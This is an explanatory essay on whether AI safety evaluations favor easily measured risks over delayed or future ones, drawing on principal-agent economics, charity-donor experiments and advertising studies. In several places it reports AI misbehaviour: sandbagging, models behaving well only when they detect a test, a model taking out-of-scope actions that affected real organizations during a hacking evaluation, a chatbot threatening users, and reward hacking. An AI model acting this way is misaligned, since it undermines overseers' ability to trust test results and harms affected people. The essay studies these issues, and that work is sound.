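# Do AI Safety Evaluations Favor What Is Easy to Measure over Long-Term Risks?

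## What AI evaluations test, and three meanings of "long horizon"

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or how it affects its users. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the field's methods, counts work as an evaluation if the tester picks a specific property or risk, has a method for gathering evidence about it, and has some way to draw conclusions from that evidence. A benchmark is narrower. It is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, so anyone can run the same test on two models and compare the scores. An evaluation may combine several benchmarks with other work, such as red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave.

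Testers have limited money, staff and time, and some dangers are much easier to test for than others. A researcher can check in an afternoon whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb. Finding out whether a year of daily conversation makes users lonelier takes at least a year, and by then the company has probably replaced the model. The worry is that testers focus on the dangers that are easiest to test for and give slower or more distant ones less attention than they deserve.

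### Who runs the tests, and what depends on them

The companies that build AI models run their own evaluations. Anthropic writes in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that the results inform whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to release it with, and what the next round of safety training and research should focus on. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, likewise finds that companies and governments base major release decisions partly on such tests. In 2025, for example, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons.

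Some developers decide in advance how they will act on test results. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, describes "if-then commitments", in which a developer agrees to take a specific step, such as pausing training or improving security, if its systems reach a certain level of capability. Such a commitment does not take effect if the test misses the capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks first released in September 2023, works partly through commitments of this kind.

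Independent evaluators check the companies' work, with varying freedom. When the nonprofit METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it did so under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Access widened in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like" access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed OpenAI's agreements but argued that they fell short of what the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. NPR's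 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the program as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised.

Governments also test AI models. Britain launched the first state-backed institute for advanced AI safety, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in November 2023, according to the institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). Institutes in several other countries belong to an international network that publishes joint advice on testing, including AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. Among academics, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, combined five benchmarks covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception, and ran them on 24 models. Demand for evaluations may grow, since California and dozens of countries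 want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

An evaluation portfolio is the set of evaluations that a lab, funder, institute or whole field pays for, viewed in terms of how it divides effort among risks. A single lab can plan its portfolio, but nobody plans the field's, which is the sum of what these organizations separately decide to test.

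### Capability, tendency and effects on users

A capability test measures what a system can do when someone tells it to try. For example, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a "capture-the-flag" challenge, a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Scoring is easy because the model either retrieves the data or does not.

It is harder to say what a failure means. *Safety by Measurement* presents tests of dangerous capabilities as a search for an upper bound on what a model can do, in which the tester supplies tools and pushes the model to its limit. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that these tests give only a lower bound, so safety measures must go beyond what the tests reveal by an unknown margin. The second view is safer to act on. A success proves that the model can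 do the task, but a failure may mean that the tester prompted it badly or that the model was "sandbagging" (deliberately scoring below its real ability). *Safety by Measurement* also accepts that testers can confirm a capability but never prove one absent.

A tendency test measures what a system does when it has a choice. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated scenarios as research assistants inside an AI company and checked whether they tried to sabotage safety research. They also examined whether the models could tell the simulation from real use, because a model that recognizes a test might behave well only during the test. RealityTest, a much simpler tendency test that UK AISI published in June 2026, measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask.

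One exercise can produce both kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs of UK AISI's hacking evaluation, Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organizations. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. The testers meant to measure hacking skill, but they also learned something about how the model behaves while using it.

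To test effects on users, researchers have to measure people. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants labeled data using suggestions from an AI system, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. A tester who looked only at the system's output could have counted the wrong suggestions but could not have known how many of them participants left uncorrected.

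Because studies of people cost more, testers often score the model's responses and infer the effect on users. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for a $5 million grant program on how AI affects users' wellbeing, advises evaluators to count two kinds of failure in a response, harm and needless refusal. Scoring these failures is reasonable, but it measures a tendency of the model. Anyone who draws conclusions about users' wellbeing from that score is using a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the outcome that matters. A proxy used to predict a later outcome, such as a user's loneliness next year, is a surrogate.

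### Three meanings of "long horizon"

People who complain that evaluators neglect the long term may have quite different gaps in mind.

"Long horizon" can refer to a **long task**, meaning work that takes an AI agent, or a skilled person, many hours or days. METR tests for this with its Time Horizon suite of software tasks, which it started to run on GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers adopted long tasks gradually. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and just asked them a user's question.

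"Long horizon" can refer to a **delayed effect**, harm that builds up in people or institutions over months or years of use, even though the system's own work may be trivial and brief.

"Long horizon" can also refer to a **future-system risk**, harm that people expect from systems more capable than those now available for testing. Testing a current model for longer cannot settle whether that harm will occur. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its own assessment that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale", in which case good results on one model would be a poor guide to the next.

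A portfolio of evaluations can cover one of these meanings and neglect another. Emotional dependence on a chatbot, which Bengio and colleagues describe as involving intense emotional need and an unhealthy pattern of submission, is a delayed effect. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of heightened attachment, and they note that long-term studies are scarce. Dependence can develop over hundreds of short exchanges that would each look harmless in a test, and it requires neither a long task nor a stronger model. A lab could therefore test its agents on week-long programming projects and hire a team to think about superhuman systems without learning whether its chatbot makes people dependent.

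Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Bengio and colleagues say it would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. Testers cannot wait for loss of control to happen and then measure it, so they look for these conditions in existing systems. Long-task tests are useful because a system that escaped control would probably have to carry out a long plan. Sabotage tests like the one at UK AISI are also useful. Following chatbot users for a year would be the right way to study emotional dependence, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether a future system will resist shutdown.

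The three meanings are not sharply distinct. Bengio and colleagues describe a "passive" loss of control, in which people gradually lose control by relying on AI for so many decisions. This effect is delayed, but it could happen with systems no more capable than today's. Whether a system counts as a future one also depends on who is testing. AI companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, and Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe loss-of-control risks may arise inside the companies, long before release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents already in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which a tester who sees only released models would count as future systems.

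### Imbalance, bias, and "at the expense of"

Suppose an institute spends nine-tenths of its testing hours on hacking and one-tenth on emotional dependence. This is an imbalance, meaning that some risks get much less effort than others, whatever the reason. It may be justified, either because hacking is the greater danger or because the institute learns more from an hour of hacking tests. Even an enormous danger can deserve little testing if no test that anyone knows how to build would change what people do about it. The money might then do more good in basic research.

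Measurability is how cheaply, quickly and convincingly a tester can score a risk. A portfolio of evaluations has a measurability bias if it puts more effort into easily measured risks than the importance of those risks and the value of the information justify. Drift is a measurability bias that grows over time. Even a lopsided count of tests by topic cannot establish bias by itself, because that also requires an independent view of how the effort should be divided.

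Critics often say that quick tests grow *at the expense of* work on long-term risks, and the word "over" in the title question also suggests that effort was taken from something else. For example, an evaluator might spend 80 hours on quick tests and 20 on slow ones. If a new grant pays for another 100 hours of quick tests, the split becomes 180 to 20. If the evaluator instead moves ten hours from slow tests to quick ones, it becomes 90 to 10. The share of slow work falls from 20% to 10% either way, but slow tests lose hours only in the second case. The grant might have paid for slow tests instead, but showing this would require knowing what the funder would otherwise have done with the money.

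Measurability bias concerns which measures people adopt. It is easy to confuse with Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which training an AI system with feedback on its answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, but no better at being right. Even if an institute divided its effort perfectly among risks, developers could still train their models to pass its tests.

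### How critics put the worry in 2024 and 2025

In *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2024) wrote that much work on evaluations seemed to follow the pattern "Something must be done. This is something. Therefore this must be done." Ngo offered this as a concern, not a confident conclusion, and did not count good and bad proposals. Ngo also listed four criteria for judging evaluation ideas and said that proposals often failed all of them.

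On this view, an evaluation should allow scientifically rigorous measurement. It should track improvement over orders of magnitude, unlike a pass mark such as the Turing test, which is informative only around the time that models reach it. It should also focus on clearly worrying capabilities and motivate a useful response. Ngo expected that, by default, demonstrations and "warning shots" would drive action better than evaluations.

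The criterion about worrying capabilities is now dated. Ngo's example of a weak choice was the automation of AI research, which in 2024 seemed alarming mainly to people who already believed that AI might cause a catastrophe. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* included an updated threshold for that capability. The criterion about useful responses has held up better. It matters for any claim that evaluations are biased, because the value of a test depends on what people would do differently after seeing the result.

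Ngo also remarked that evaluation research is unusually easy to start, which can hide how hard it is to do well. This is related to the worry about measurability, but it is more about how easy the field is to enter than how evaluators choose among risks. Grey and Segerie addressed that worry more directly in 2025. They wrote that evaluators should work backwards from what could go wrong to a test, instead of starting from what is easy to measure. They also warned that a widely used list of dangerous capabilities might favor those that people can readily identify or already understand.

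Ngo, however, put rigorous measurement first on the list. Ngo distinguished things that researchers can easily study in a lab from things "entangled with a lot of real-world complexity", and dismissed most attempts to predict a model's economic or scientific impact from tests of the model alone. Ngo also favored simple tests, arguing that every arbitrary choice in the design gives the tester another chance to get the result they wanted. Applied strictly, the measurement criterion would count against many tests for delayed effects. For example, whether a user is lonelier after a year depends on friends, work and health as well as on the chatbot.

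## Theory: why effort moves toward what can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic explanation of why people neglect work that nobody can measure. One of its main examples is a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Reformers who supported the idea expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Both sides could be right, because a bonus can make teachers work harder and also change what they work on.

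### The two-task model

In a principal-agent model, a principal (here the school) pays an agent (here the teacher) for effort that the principal cannot see. The teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into higher-order thinking. The school sees only a test score, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ₁². It pays a wage of a₁x + β, where β is a fixed salary and a₁ is the bonus per point. The best bonus depends on the following quantities:

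- B₁ and B₂ are what the school gains from one more unit of effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking.
- C is the teacher's personal cost of effort. C₁ and C₂ are the costs of one more unit on each task, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which those costs rise as the teacher does more of the same task.
- C₁₂ is how much work on one task raises the cost of more work on the other. If it is positive, the tasks are substitutes: a teacher who drills all morning has less energy for discussion. If it is negative, they are complements, and doing one makes the other easier.
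- r is the teacher's aversion to risk.

The teacher adds effort to each task until the burden of one more unit equals the pay for it, so C₁ = a₁ and C₂ = 0. The teacher still puts some effort into higher-order thinking when C₂ = 0, since Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers do some of it unpaid, up to the point where more would become a burden.

If the school raises the bonus by one unit, t₁ rises by 1/(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂), and t₂ changes by −C₁₂/C₂₂ times that amount. The school wants the bonus that maximizes the joint surplus, B − C − ½rσ₁²a₁². The last term is the extra pay that the teacher needs for accepting a wage that depends partly on luck. At the best bonus, a slight increase brings no further gain:

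(B₁ − a₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂) = rσ₁²a₁

The left side is the value of the extra drilling, minus its cost to the teacher and minus the value of the discussion it displaces. The right side is the cost of the added risk. Solving for a₁ gives:

a₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The table shows the result when C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1, rσ₁² = 1 and B₁ = 1.

| Relation between the tasks | C₁₂ | B₂ | Best bonus a₁ |
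|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, equally valuable | 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Substitutes, unmeasured task worth twice as much | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither affects the other's cost | 0 | any | 0.5 |
| Complements, equally valuable | −0.5 | 1 | 0.86 |

When the tasks are substitutes, each unit of bonus adds 4/3 of a unit of drilling and removes 2/3 of a unit of higher-order thinking. If the two are equally valuable, the school gains more than it loses, so a small bonus is worthwhile. If higher-order thinking is worth twice as much, the loss cancels the gain and the school should pay no bonus, even if the test is perfectly accurate. When C₁₂ is zero, the bonus doesn't reduce higher-order thinking, and only the cost of risk keeps the bonus down to 0.5.

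A school that follows the formula will not push teachers too far toward the test, but one that overlooks the unmeasured task will. It would act as if B₂ were zero and set a bonus of 0.57. Drilling would then rise by 0.76 units and higher-order thinking would fall by 0.38. If a unit of higher-order thinking is worth twice as much as a unit of drilling, students are no better off, and the school has paid for extra effort and risk.

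Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a home contractor who can spend time on finishing punctually, which is easy to verify, or on attention to detail, which is hard to verify. If the job is worthless without some attention to detail, and the contractor can move time freely between the two, the best contract contains no bonus for punctuality. This could explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even where they could measure some of the work. Employers can also split the work, giving one person the easily measured tasks with strong bonuses and another person the rest with weak ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom caution that employers cannot always separate tasks, since the worker who produces the output usually also determines its quality.

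### An aid agency under an impatient government

*The Politics of Aid Effectiveness* (Olofsgård 2012), a working paper from the Stockholm Institute of Transition Economics, adapts the two-task model to a foreign aid agency that can improve its results in two ways. It can choose better projects, though staff attached to the old ones will resist. It can also shift money and people from "learning", such as training local staff, to "operations", such as hiring foreign experts who deliver quickly. This shift makes the current year's results look better but weakens the institutions that a country needs later.

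Let q be the quality of the projects and s the shift of resources from learning to operations, where s = 0 is the best split. The immediately verifiable result is q + s plus noise, and the contribution to long-run development is q − s²/2 plus noise and a constant. Changing projects costs the agency ½c₁q², and shifting resources costs it ½c₂s².

A patient government rewards the agency for long-run development, so the agency works only on its projects and takes no resources from learning (s = 0). An impatient government rewards the immediate result and cannot tell whether it came from better projects or from neglected training. If the incentive has strength b, the agency sets q = b/c₁ and s = b/c₂, so any reward that improves the projects also takes resources from learning.

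Three things limit the damage:

- **Patience.** A government that cares about the long run does not reward the shift.
- **Noisy evaluation.** If luck has a large effect on results, strong incentives expose the agency to a lot of risk, and even an impatient government weakens them.
- **The cost of shifting resources.** If c₂ is high, the agency moves little away from learning.

Randomized trials reduce the noise in evaluation, which lets an impatient government set stronger incentives. Olofsgård's paper, subtitled *Why Better Tools can Make for Worse Outcomes*, shows that this can reduce the contribution to development, but only if c₂² is less than c₁, meaning that shifting resources is easy relative to changing projects.

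For example, let c₁ = 1 and suppose that better evaluation reduces the product of noise and risk aversion from 3 to 0. If c₂ = 2, the gain in development over having no incentive rises from 0.32 to 0.88. If c₂ = 0.5, it falls from 0 to −1. An impatient government can also do more for development than a patient one. With c₂ = 2 and the noisier evaluation, the gain under a patient government would be only 0.25, compared with 0.32, because its weaker incentive overcomes less of the agency's resistance to change. Olofsgård treats the impatient government's lower contribution to development as obvious, but this case is an exception under the paper's own formulas.

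Unlike most funders, the patient government can also observe long-run development and pay for it. A funder who cares about users' loneliness next year but cannot observe it is in the school's position, and has to weaken the reward for quick results or find another way to protect the slow work. The paper explains how a distortion could arise, but it contains no spending data from which to estimate its size.

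### When policy waits for strong evidence

Even if nobody pays for scores, ease of measurement can affect which risks governments act on. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that regulators who demand a high standard of evidence will systematically neglect some risks, because some harms are much easier to study than others. Explicit bias in a language model is usually easy to spot, and developers can train the model not to make harmful statements about a group. Subtler bias, in the words and concepts the model associates with different people, persists after that training. A regulator who waited for equally strong evidence on both would probably act on explicit bias first, even if the subtler bias did more harm.

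Unprecedented harms leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger had launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Companies also control much of the evidence. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023, and lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing.

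The people Casper and colleagues criticize hold a narrower view than the slogan "evidence-based policy" suggests. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, for example, asked for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues agree that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, which restricts what developers can do with their systems. But they reject it as a reason to delay process regulation, which covers how developers work and includes rules on registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents. These rules produce the missing evidence, so waiting for that evidence before adopting them would be circular.

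That is the most convincing part of their case. The broader claim about neglect rests on examples and historical parallels, such as the tobacco industry's calls for more research, and Casper and colleagues do not estimate how much harm regulators have overlooked. A lower standard of evidence would also lead regulators to act on more false alarms. But if regulators respond only to clear results, evaluators who want to influence them have good reason to study risks that produce clear results.

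### Why favoring measurable risks can be right

Testers should consider how much they learn per dollar, and they may learn more per dollar from a cheap test. Suppose two harms are equally bad. A $20,000 test has a 10% chance of finding a problem that the developer would then fix, and a $1 million study of users has a 50% chance. The test is ten times as likely to prevent harm per dollar, so a funder should pay for it first, even though the study is more likely to find a problem. Clear results are also more likely to change a decision, because a company can more easily dismiss ambiguous ones.

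This advantage shrinks as testers repeat similar tests. Fifty cheap tests of the same behavior will reveal less than fifty times as much as one. A funder should move to the slow study once it would prevent more harm per dollar than the next cheap test. Finding that point for a whole portfolio, however, requires estimates for every risk in it.

European regulators face this choice because, since August 2025, EU law has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) argues that the burden of a test should be proportionate to the information it provides. It suggests starting with cheap tests, such as multiple-choice questions. A model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to succeed at the real one, so the failure may be enough to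 rule out elevated risk. If the model does well or the result is unclear, testers move on to more realistic and expensive methods.

They illustrate the idea with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest, gives the model the code segments that contain the flaw. A model that fails even with this help probably poses little risk of this kind, while success is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work, and CyberGym covers more flaws at what appears to be the highest cost. A regulator might require only HonestCyberEval unless it saw signs of higher risk.

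The method works well for capabilities, provided the model is trying, but it does not transfer easily to delayed effects. Mougan and colleagues can treat failure on an easy task as ruling out success on a hard one, because a model that can do the hard task should manage the easy one. No such relation holds between a single chat and a year of use, so a harmless answer in one chat would not justify skipping the year-long study.

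Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, measured how much testers can gain by concentrating their effort. They used 824 recorded trials of an AI agent handling 70 airline customer-service scenarios, and scored each scenario from 1 (looking up information) to 5 (an action the agent could not undo). Their method chose each trial using these scores, the features of the scenario and the failures found so far. With 50 trials, it found 86% of the severity-weighted failures that a tester with perfect hindsight could have found, while spreading the trials evenly found 25%. The method also found five times as much per dollar.

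The result supports dividing effort unequally, but not by ease of measurement. Every scenario was already easy to score, and the method prioritized those where failure mattered more. A simpler method that pursued frequent failures regardless of severity found 67%. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that incorrect severity scores could steer testing away from serious failures, and that nobody should treat a rarely tested scenario as safe.

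Scientists also benefit from trying approaches whose value they do not yet know. In *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how scientific labs allocate resources, simulated labs that did no exploring produced substantially fewer papers and citations. A tester who always chose the studies currently estimated to give the most information per dollar would never learn whether better methods could make the slow studies cheaper.

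### Which assumptions fit AI labs and funders

In the two-task model applied to AI evaluation, the evaluator is the agent, and the lab's leadership or an outside funder is the principal. The bonus a₁ stands for whatever evaluators gain from a clear score, such as a publication, a renewed grant or influence over a release.

When a budget is fixed, money spent on quick tests cannot pay for slow ones, and an engineer who spends a week writing benchmark questions cannot spend it building a longer test. Machine learning contests involve a similar trade-off. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) describes contestants who put too much effort into mechanically raising their visible score, which AI tools have made easy, and too little into the creative work that the organizers want. The comparison is imperfect because quick safety tests have real value, whereas mechanically raising a score does not benefit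 the organizers.

Some evaluation work is complementary, meaning that work on one test makes another easier. A team that builds a simulated computer network for short hacking tests can reuse it for tasks that last days, so rewarding the short tests could lead to more long ones. Rewarding short tests would do much less for studies of loneliness, which need participants, months of follow-up and probably different staff. Under the model, neglect of delayed effects is therefore a greater worry than neglect of long tasks.

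*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong et al., 2026) describes investors directing capital toward companies whose models score well, which makes high scores more valuable. The paper simulates a market of six AI companies in which benchmarks give reasoning and coding more weight than users do. Companies could learn which investments raised their scores fastest, even if users needed something else. Dave and colleagues built this mismatch into the simulation and present the results as hypotheses. They also study developers chasing scores, an example of Goodhart's law, more than evaluators choosing which risks to test.

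Evaluators may get much less reward for scores than this picture suggests. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. Those in industry said that companies based important decisions on internal red-teaming, user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. Some developers did not know whether anyone used their benchmarks. This weakens the assumption for published benchmarks, though companies may still favor internal tests that give quick answers. Five interviews are also very few, and the participants worked on topics such as mental health, bias and toxicity, so the interviews reveal little about teams that test for catastrophic risks.

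**Staff who care about the unmeasured task.** Many people who work on AI safety presumably care about slow and distant risks whether or not anyone rewards them. Teachers in the two-task model likewise do some unpaid work on higher-order thinking. Those who enjoy this work more do more of it, but that doesn't necessarily change how much of it they drop in response to a bonus for drilling. In the example above, each unit of bonus still removes 2/3 of a unit. Staff protect the slow work if they refuse to cut it when rewards for quick work rise, which corresponds to a large C₂₂. If the tasks are equally valuable, raising C₂₂ from 1 to 10 raises the best bonus from 0.29 to 0.48, because the school can reward drilling with little loss of work on higher-order thinking.

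Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a similar result for AI systems in training. They model a system that values both a high score and its designer's true goal. If it gives any weight to the score, it puts too little effort into qualities the score leaves out. If evaluators behave similarly, caring about the true goal reduces this underinvestment but does not eliminate it as long as scores also influence them.

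The school is a single employer, so it can protect higher-order thinking by lowering the bonus. A lab's leadership can likewise stop rewarding its own evaluators for quick scores. But nobody controls rewards across the whole field, so if one funder stops paying for quick scores, evaluators can still seek grants, publications and influence for them elsewhere.

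## Experiments with donors and advertisers

In the models of the teacher and the aid agency, both shift their effort toward visible results because someone rewards those results. Nobody rewards charity donors for choosing by one number instead of another, yet in experiments they also give more weight to whatever they can judge easily. Advertisers make a different mistake, which costs them money.

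### Charities seen alone and side by side

People often judge a charity by its overhead ratio, the share of its money that goes to administration. Cost-effectiveness, such as the number of lives saved per $1,000, is a better guide to how much good a donation does. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014) proposes that donors focus on overhead because it is easier to evaluate. It defines the evaluability bias as a tendency to weight an attribute by how easy it is to evaluate, instead of by criteria people would consider more relevant after reflection.

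The donor experiments compared separate evaluation, in which a person sees one option, with joint evaluation, in which a person sees two at once. If donors cared most about overhead, they would prefer the low-overhead charity in both settings.

Their first study used 94 Americans recruited online. Charity A spent $600 of every $1,000 on administration and saved five lives with the rest. Charity B spent $50 on administration and saved two lives. A third of the participants saw only A, a third only B, and a third both. All said how much they would hypothetically give, up to $500. Participants who saw a single charity gave an average of $254 to B and $156 to A. Those who saw both gave $102 to B and $310 to A.

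A donor who reads that a charity saves five lives per $1,000 probably can't tell whether five is a lot. Spending $600 of that $1,000 on administration looks bad even without a comparison, because the donor knows the amount must fall between $0 and $1,000. The number of lives also becomes easy to judge once the donor can compare the charity with one that saves two. Caviola and colleagues modeled the study on an earlier experiment by the behavioral scientist Christopher Hsee. People who saw only one music dictionary offered more for an intact copy with 10,000 entries than for a copy with 20,000 entries and a torn cover, but people who saw both offered more for the larger one.

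The second study, with 201 people, tested whether donors also value low overhead for its own sake. Three charities each saved five lives per $1,000 but had different overheads. A fourth, Charity D, had an overhead of 5% and saved only two lives per $1,000.

| Overhead of the charity that saves five lives | Average gift when seen alone | Average gift when seen with D | Average gift to D in that pair |
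|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $284 | $358 | $60 |
| 30% | $192 | $294 | $143 |
| 90% | $117 | $241 | $161 |

When donors saw only one charity, D received $316, not significantly different from the $284 given to the charity with the same overhead and more than twice the effect. These donors apparently gave little weight to the number of lives. In all three pairs the more effective charity received more, though when its overhead was 90% the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Its average gift was still a third lower than with an overhead of 5%, even though the figure of five lives already accounted for administrative spending. Donors may dislike overhead in itself or read it as a sign of waste or corruption, but the study could not distinguish between these explanations.

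Comparison had a weaker effect in the third study, in which 84 people read about two environmental charities. The first had an overhead of 60% and cut 500 tons of CO₂ per $1,000, and the second had an overhead of 5% and cut 200 tons. When people saw only one charity, the first received $129 and the second $230. When people saw both, the first received $240 and the second $181, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Donors who see both charities can tell which one cuts more CO₂, but if they have no sense of what a ton of CO₂ does, they still can't tell how much the difference matters.

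In the fourth study, 143 people saw a single charity with an overhead of 5%. Those who read that it saved two lives gave $287 on average, while those who read that it saved two of every ten people at risk gave $224. Caviola and colleagues conclude that a ratio is easier to evaluate than a count alone. But the longer wording also told donors that eight people at risk were not saved, which may partly explain the lower gifts.

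*Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?* (Spiteri, 2022) repeated the first study with 250 people in Britain, half of whom read about charities that saved animals instead of people. Participants could give up to £100 and knew that 5% of the amounts they chose would go to real charities. When the charities saved people, the low-overhead one received £79 and the more effective one £65 if each was shown alone, but £35 and £65 if they were shown side by side. When the charities saved animals, the low-overhead one received £62 and the more effective one £48 if each was shown alone, but £41 and £59 if they were shown side by side.

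The change in preference between the two settings was statistically clear for both kinds of charity. The preference for low overhead when donors saw only one charity was less certain. Spiteri's p-value of 0.045 for charities that saved people corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.09. Donors also faced slightly different choices in the two settings. When they saw two charities side by side, their average gifts added up to £100, so they were in effect dividing a fixed sum, whereas donors who saw one charity could keep some of the money.

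### Clicks and sales at eBay

Advertisers have a clearer goal than donors, because they want sales that bring in more profit than the ads cost. But many online advertisers rely on the click-through rate, the share of viewers who click on an ad. Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015) explain in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* that this rate is appealing because clicks are clearly defined, frequent and easy to count. However, some of the people who click would have visited the site anyway.

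*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) measured how often this happened at eBay, which paid search engines to place its link above the ordinary results. For several weeks in the spring of 2012, eBay stopped buying ads on searches that contained its own name, such as "eBay shoes". These ads were excellent by the usual measures, with a high click-through rate and a low price per click. Traffic to the site hardly changed without them, because people clicked eBay's free link instead. According to *Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices* (Rao and Simonov, 2018), eBay then gave up the ads, which had cost more than $50 million a year.

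Blake and colleagues randomly varied eBay's ads across geographic areas for searches that did not mention eBay. An early draft of their paper estimated that these ads caused 0.44% of eBay's sales, a loss of 68 cents on each dollar spent on them. To break even, the ads would have had to cause about 1.4% of sales. The 95% confidence interval for the estimate ran from −0.77% to 1.66%, so even an experiment with tens of millions of dollars of advertising could not rule out a modest profit.

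Without randomization, the ads looked much better because eBay spent more on search ads when people were already more inclined to buy. A statistical analysis of past sales therefore credited the ads with purchases they had not caused. The published paper reports that the true returns were a fraction of such estimates. In research on the Bing search engine, which Rao and Simonov cite, a simple comparison suggested that a company's ad on searches for its own name raised the chance of a click through to its site by 40 percentage points. The real increase, when no competitor was advertising, was 1.4 points.

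Clicks can also understate an ad's effect. Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment with 1.6 million customers of a large retailer, of whom a randomly chosen 81% could see its ads on Yahoo. About 93% of the additional sales were in physical stores, and 78% came from people who saw the ads but never clicked. Simply comparing customers who saw the ads with those who didn't would have suggested that the ads reduced sales, because heavy Yahoo users bought less from this retailer anyway.

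Marketing professionals objected to generalizing from eBay. Search Engine Watch's *eBay vs. PPC* argued that eBay is famous enough to make money without search ads, and that its past ads had performed poorly. The objection has some force, because eBay had no competitors bidding for the top position on its name. The research on Bing found that a competitor in that position takes about 18 percentage points of a company's clicks, so buying it can be worthwhile for a company with aggressive rivals. However, an ad's click-through rate will not show whether the company is in that situation.

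### When a real effect is too costly to measure

Randomization removes the bias in an estimate, but chance variation remains. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analyzes 25 experiments with large American retailers and financial companies, covering $2.8 million of advertising. The typical confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide.

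A 2013 draft of the paper, Lewis and Rao's *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, explains why, using typical figures from the retailers. A two-week campaign costs $0.14 per person. The average customer spends $7 in that time, but the standard deviation is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. Suppose the ads raise sales by 5%, or $0.35 per person. Half of that is profit, so the company earns $0.175 for every $0.14 it spends, a return of 25%.

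To detect this, the company splits its customers at random into two groups of n people and shows the ads to one of them. The average sales of the two groups will typically differ by about 75 × √(2/n) dollars by chance alone, which is the standard error. With a million people in each group, the standard error is $0.106, and the real difference of $0.35 is 3.3 times as large. With 100,000, the real difference is only 1.04 times the standard error, and the company would miss the effect 74% of the time.

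Even the larger experiment shows only that the ads had some effect. To break even, the ads must raise sales by $0.28 per person, so the company has to distinguish an increase of $0.35 from one of $0.28. Lewis and Rao treat a test as reliable if the difference of interest, d, is three standard errors, which gives a 91% chance of detecting it. Each group then needs n = 2 × (3 × 75 / d)² people. For this example, the formula gives the following requirements.

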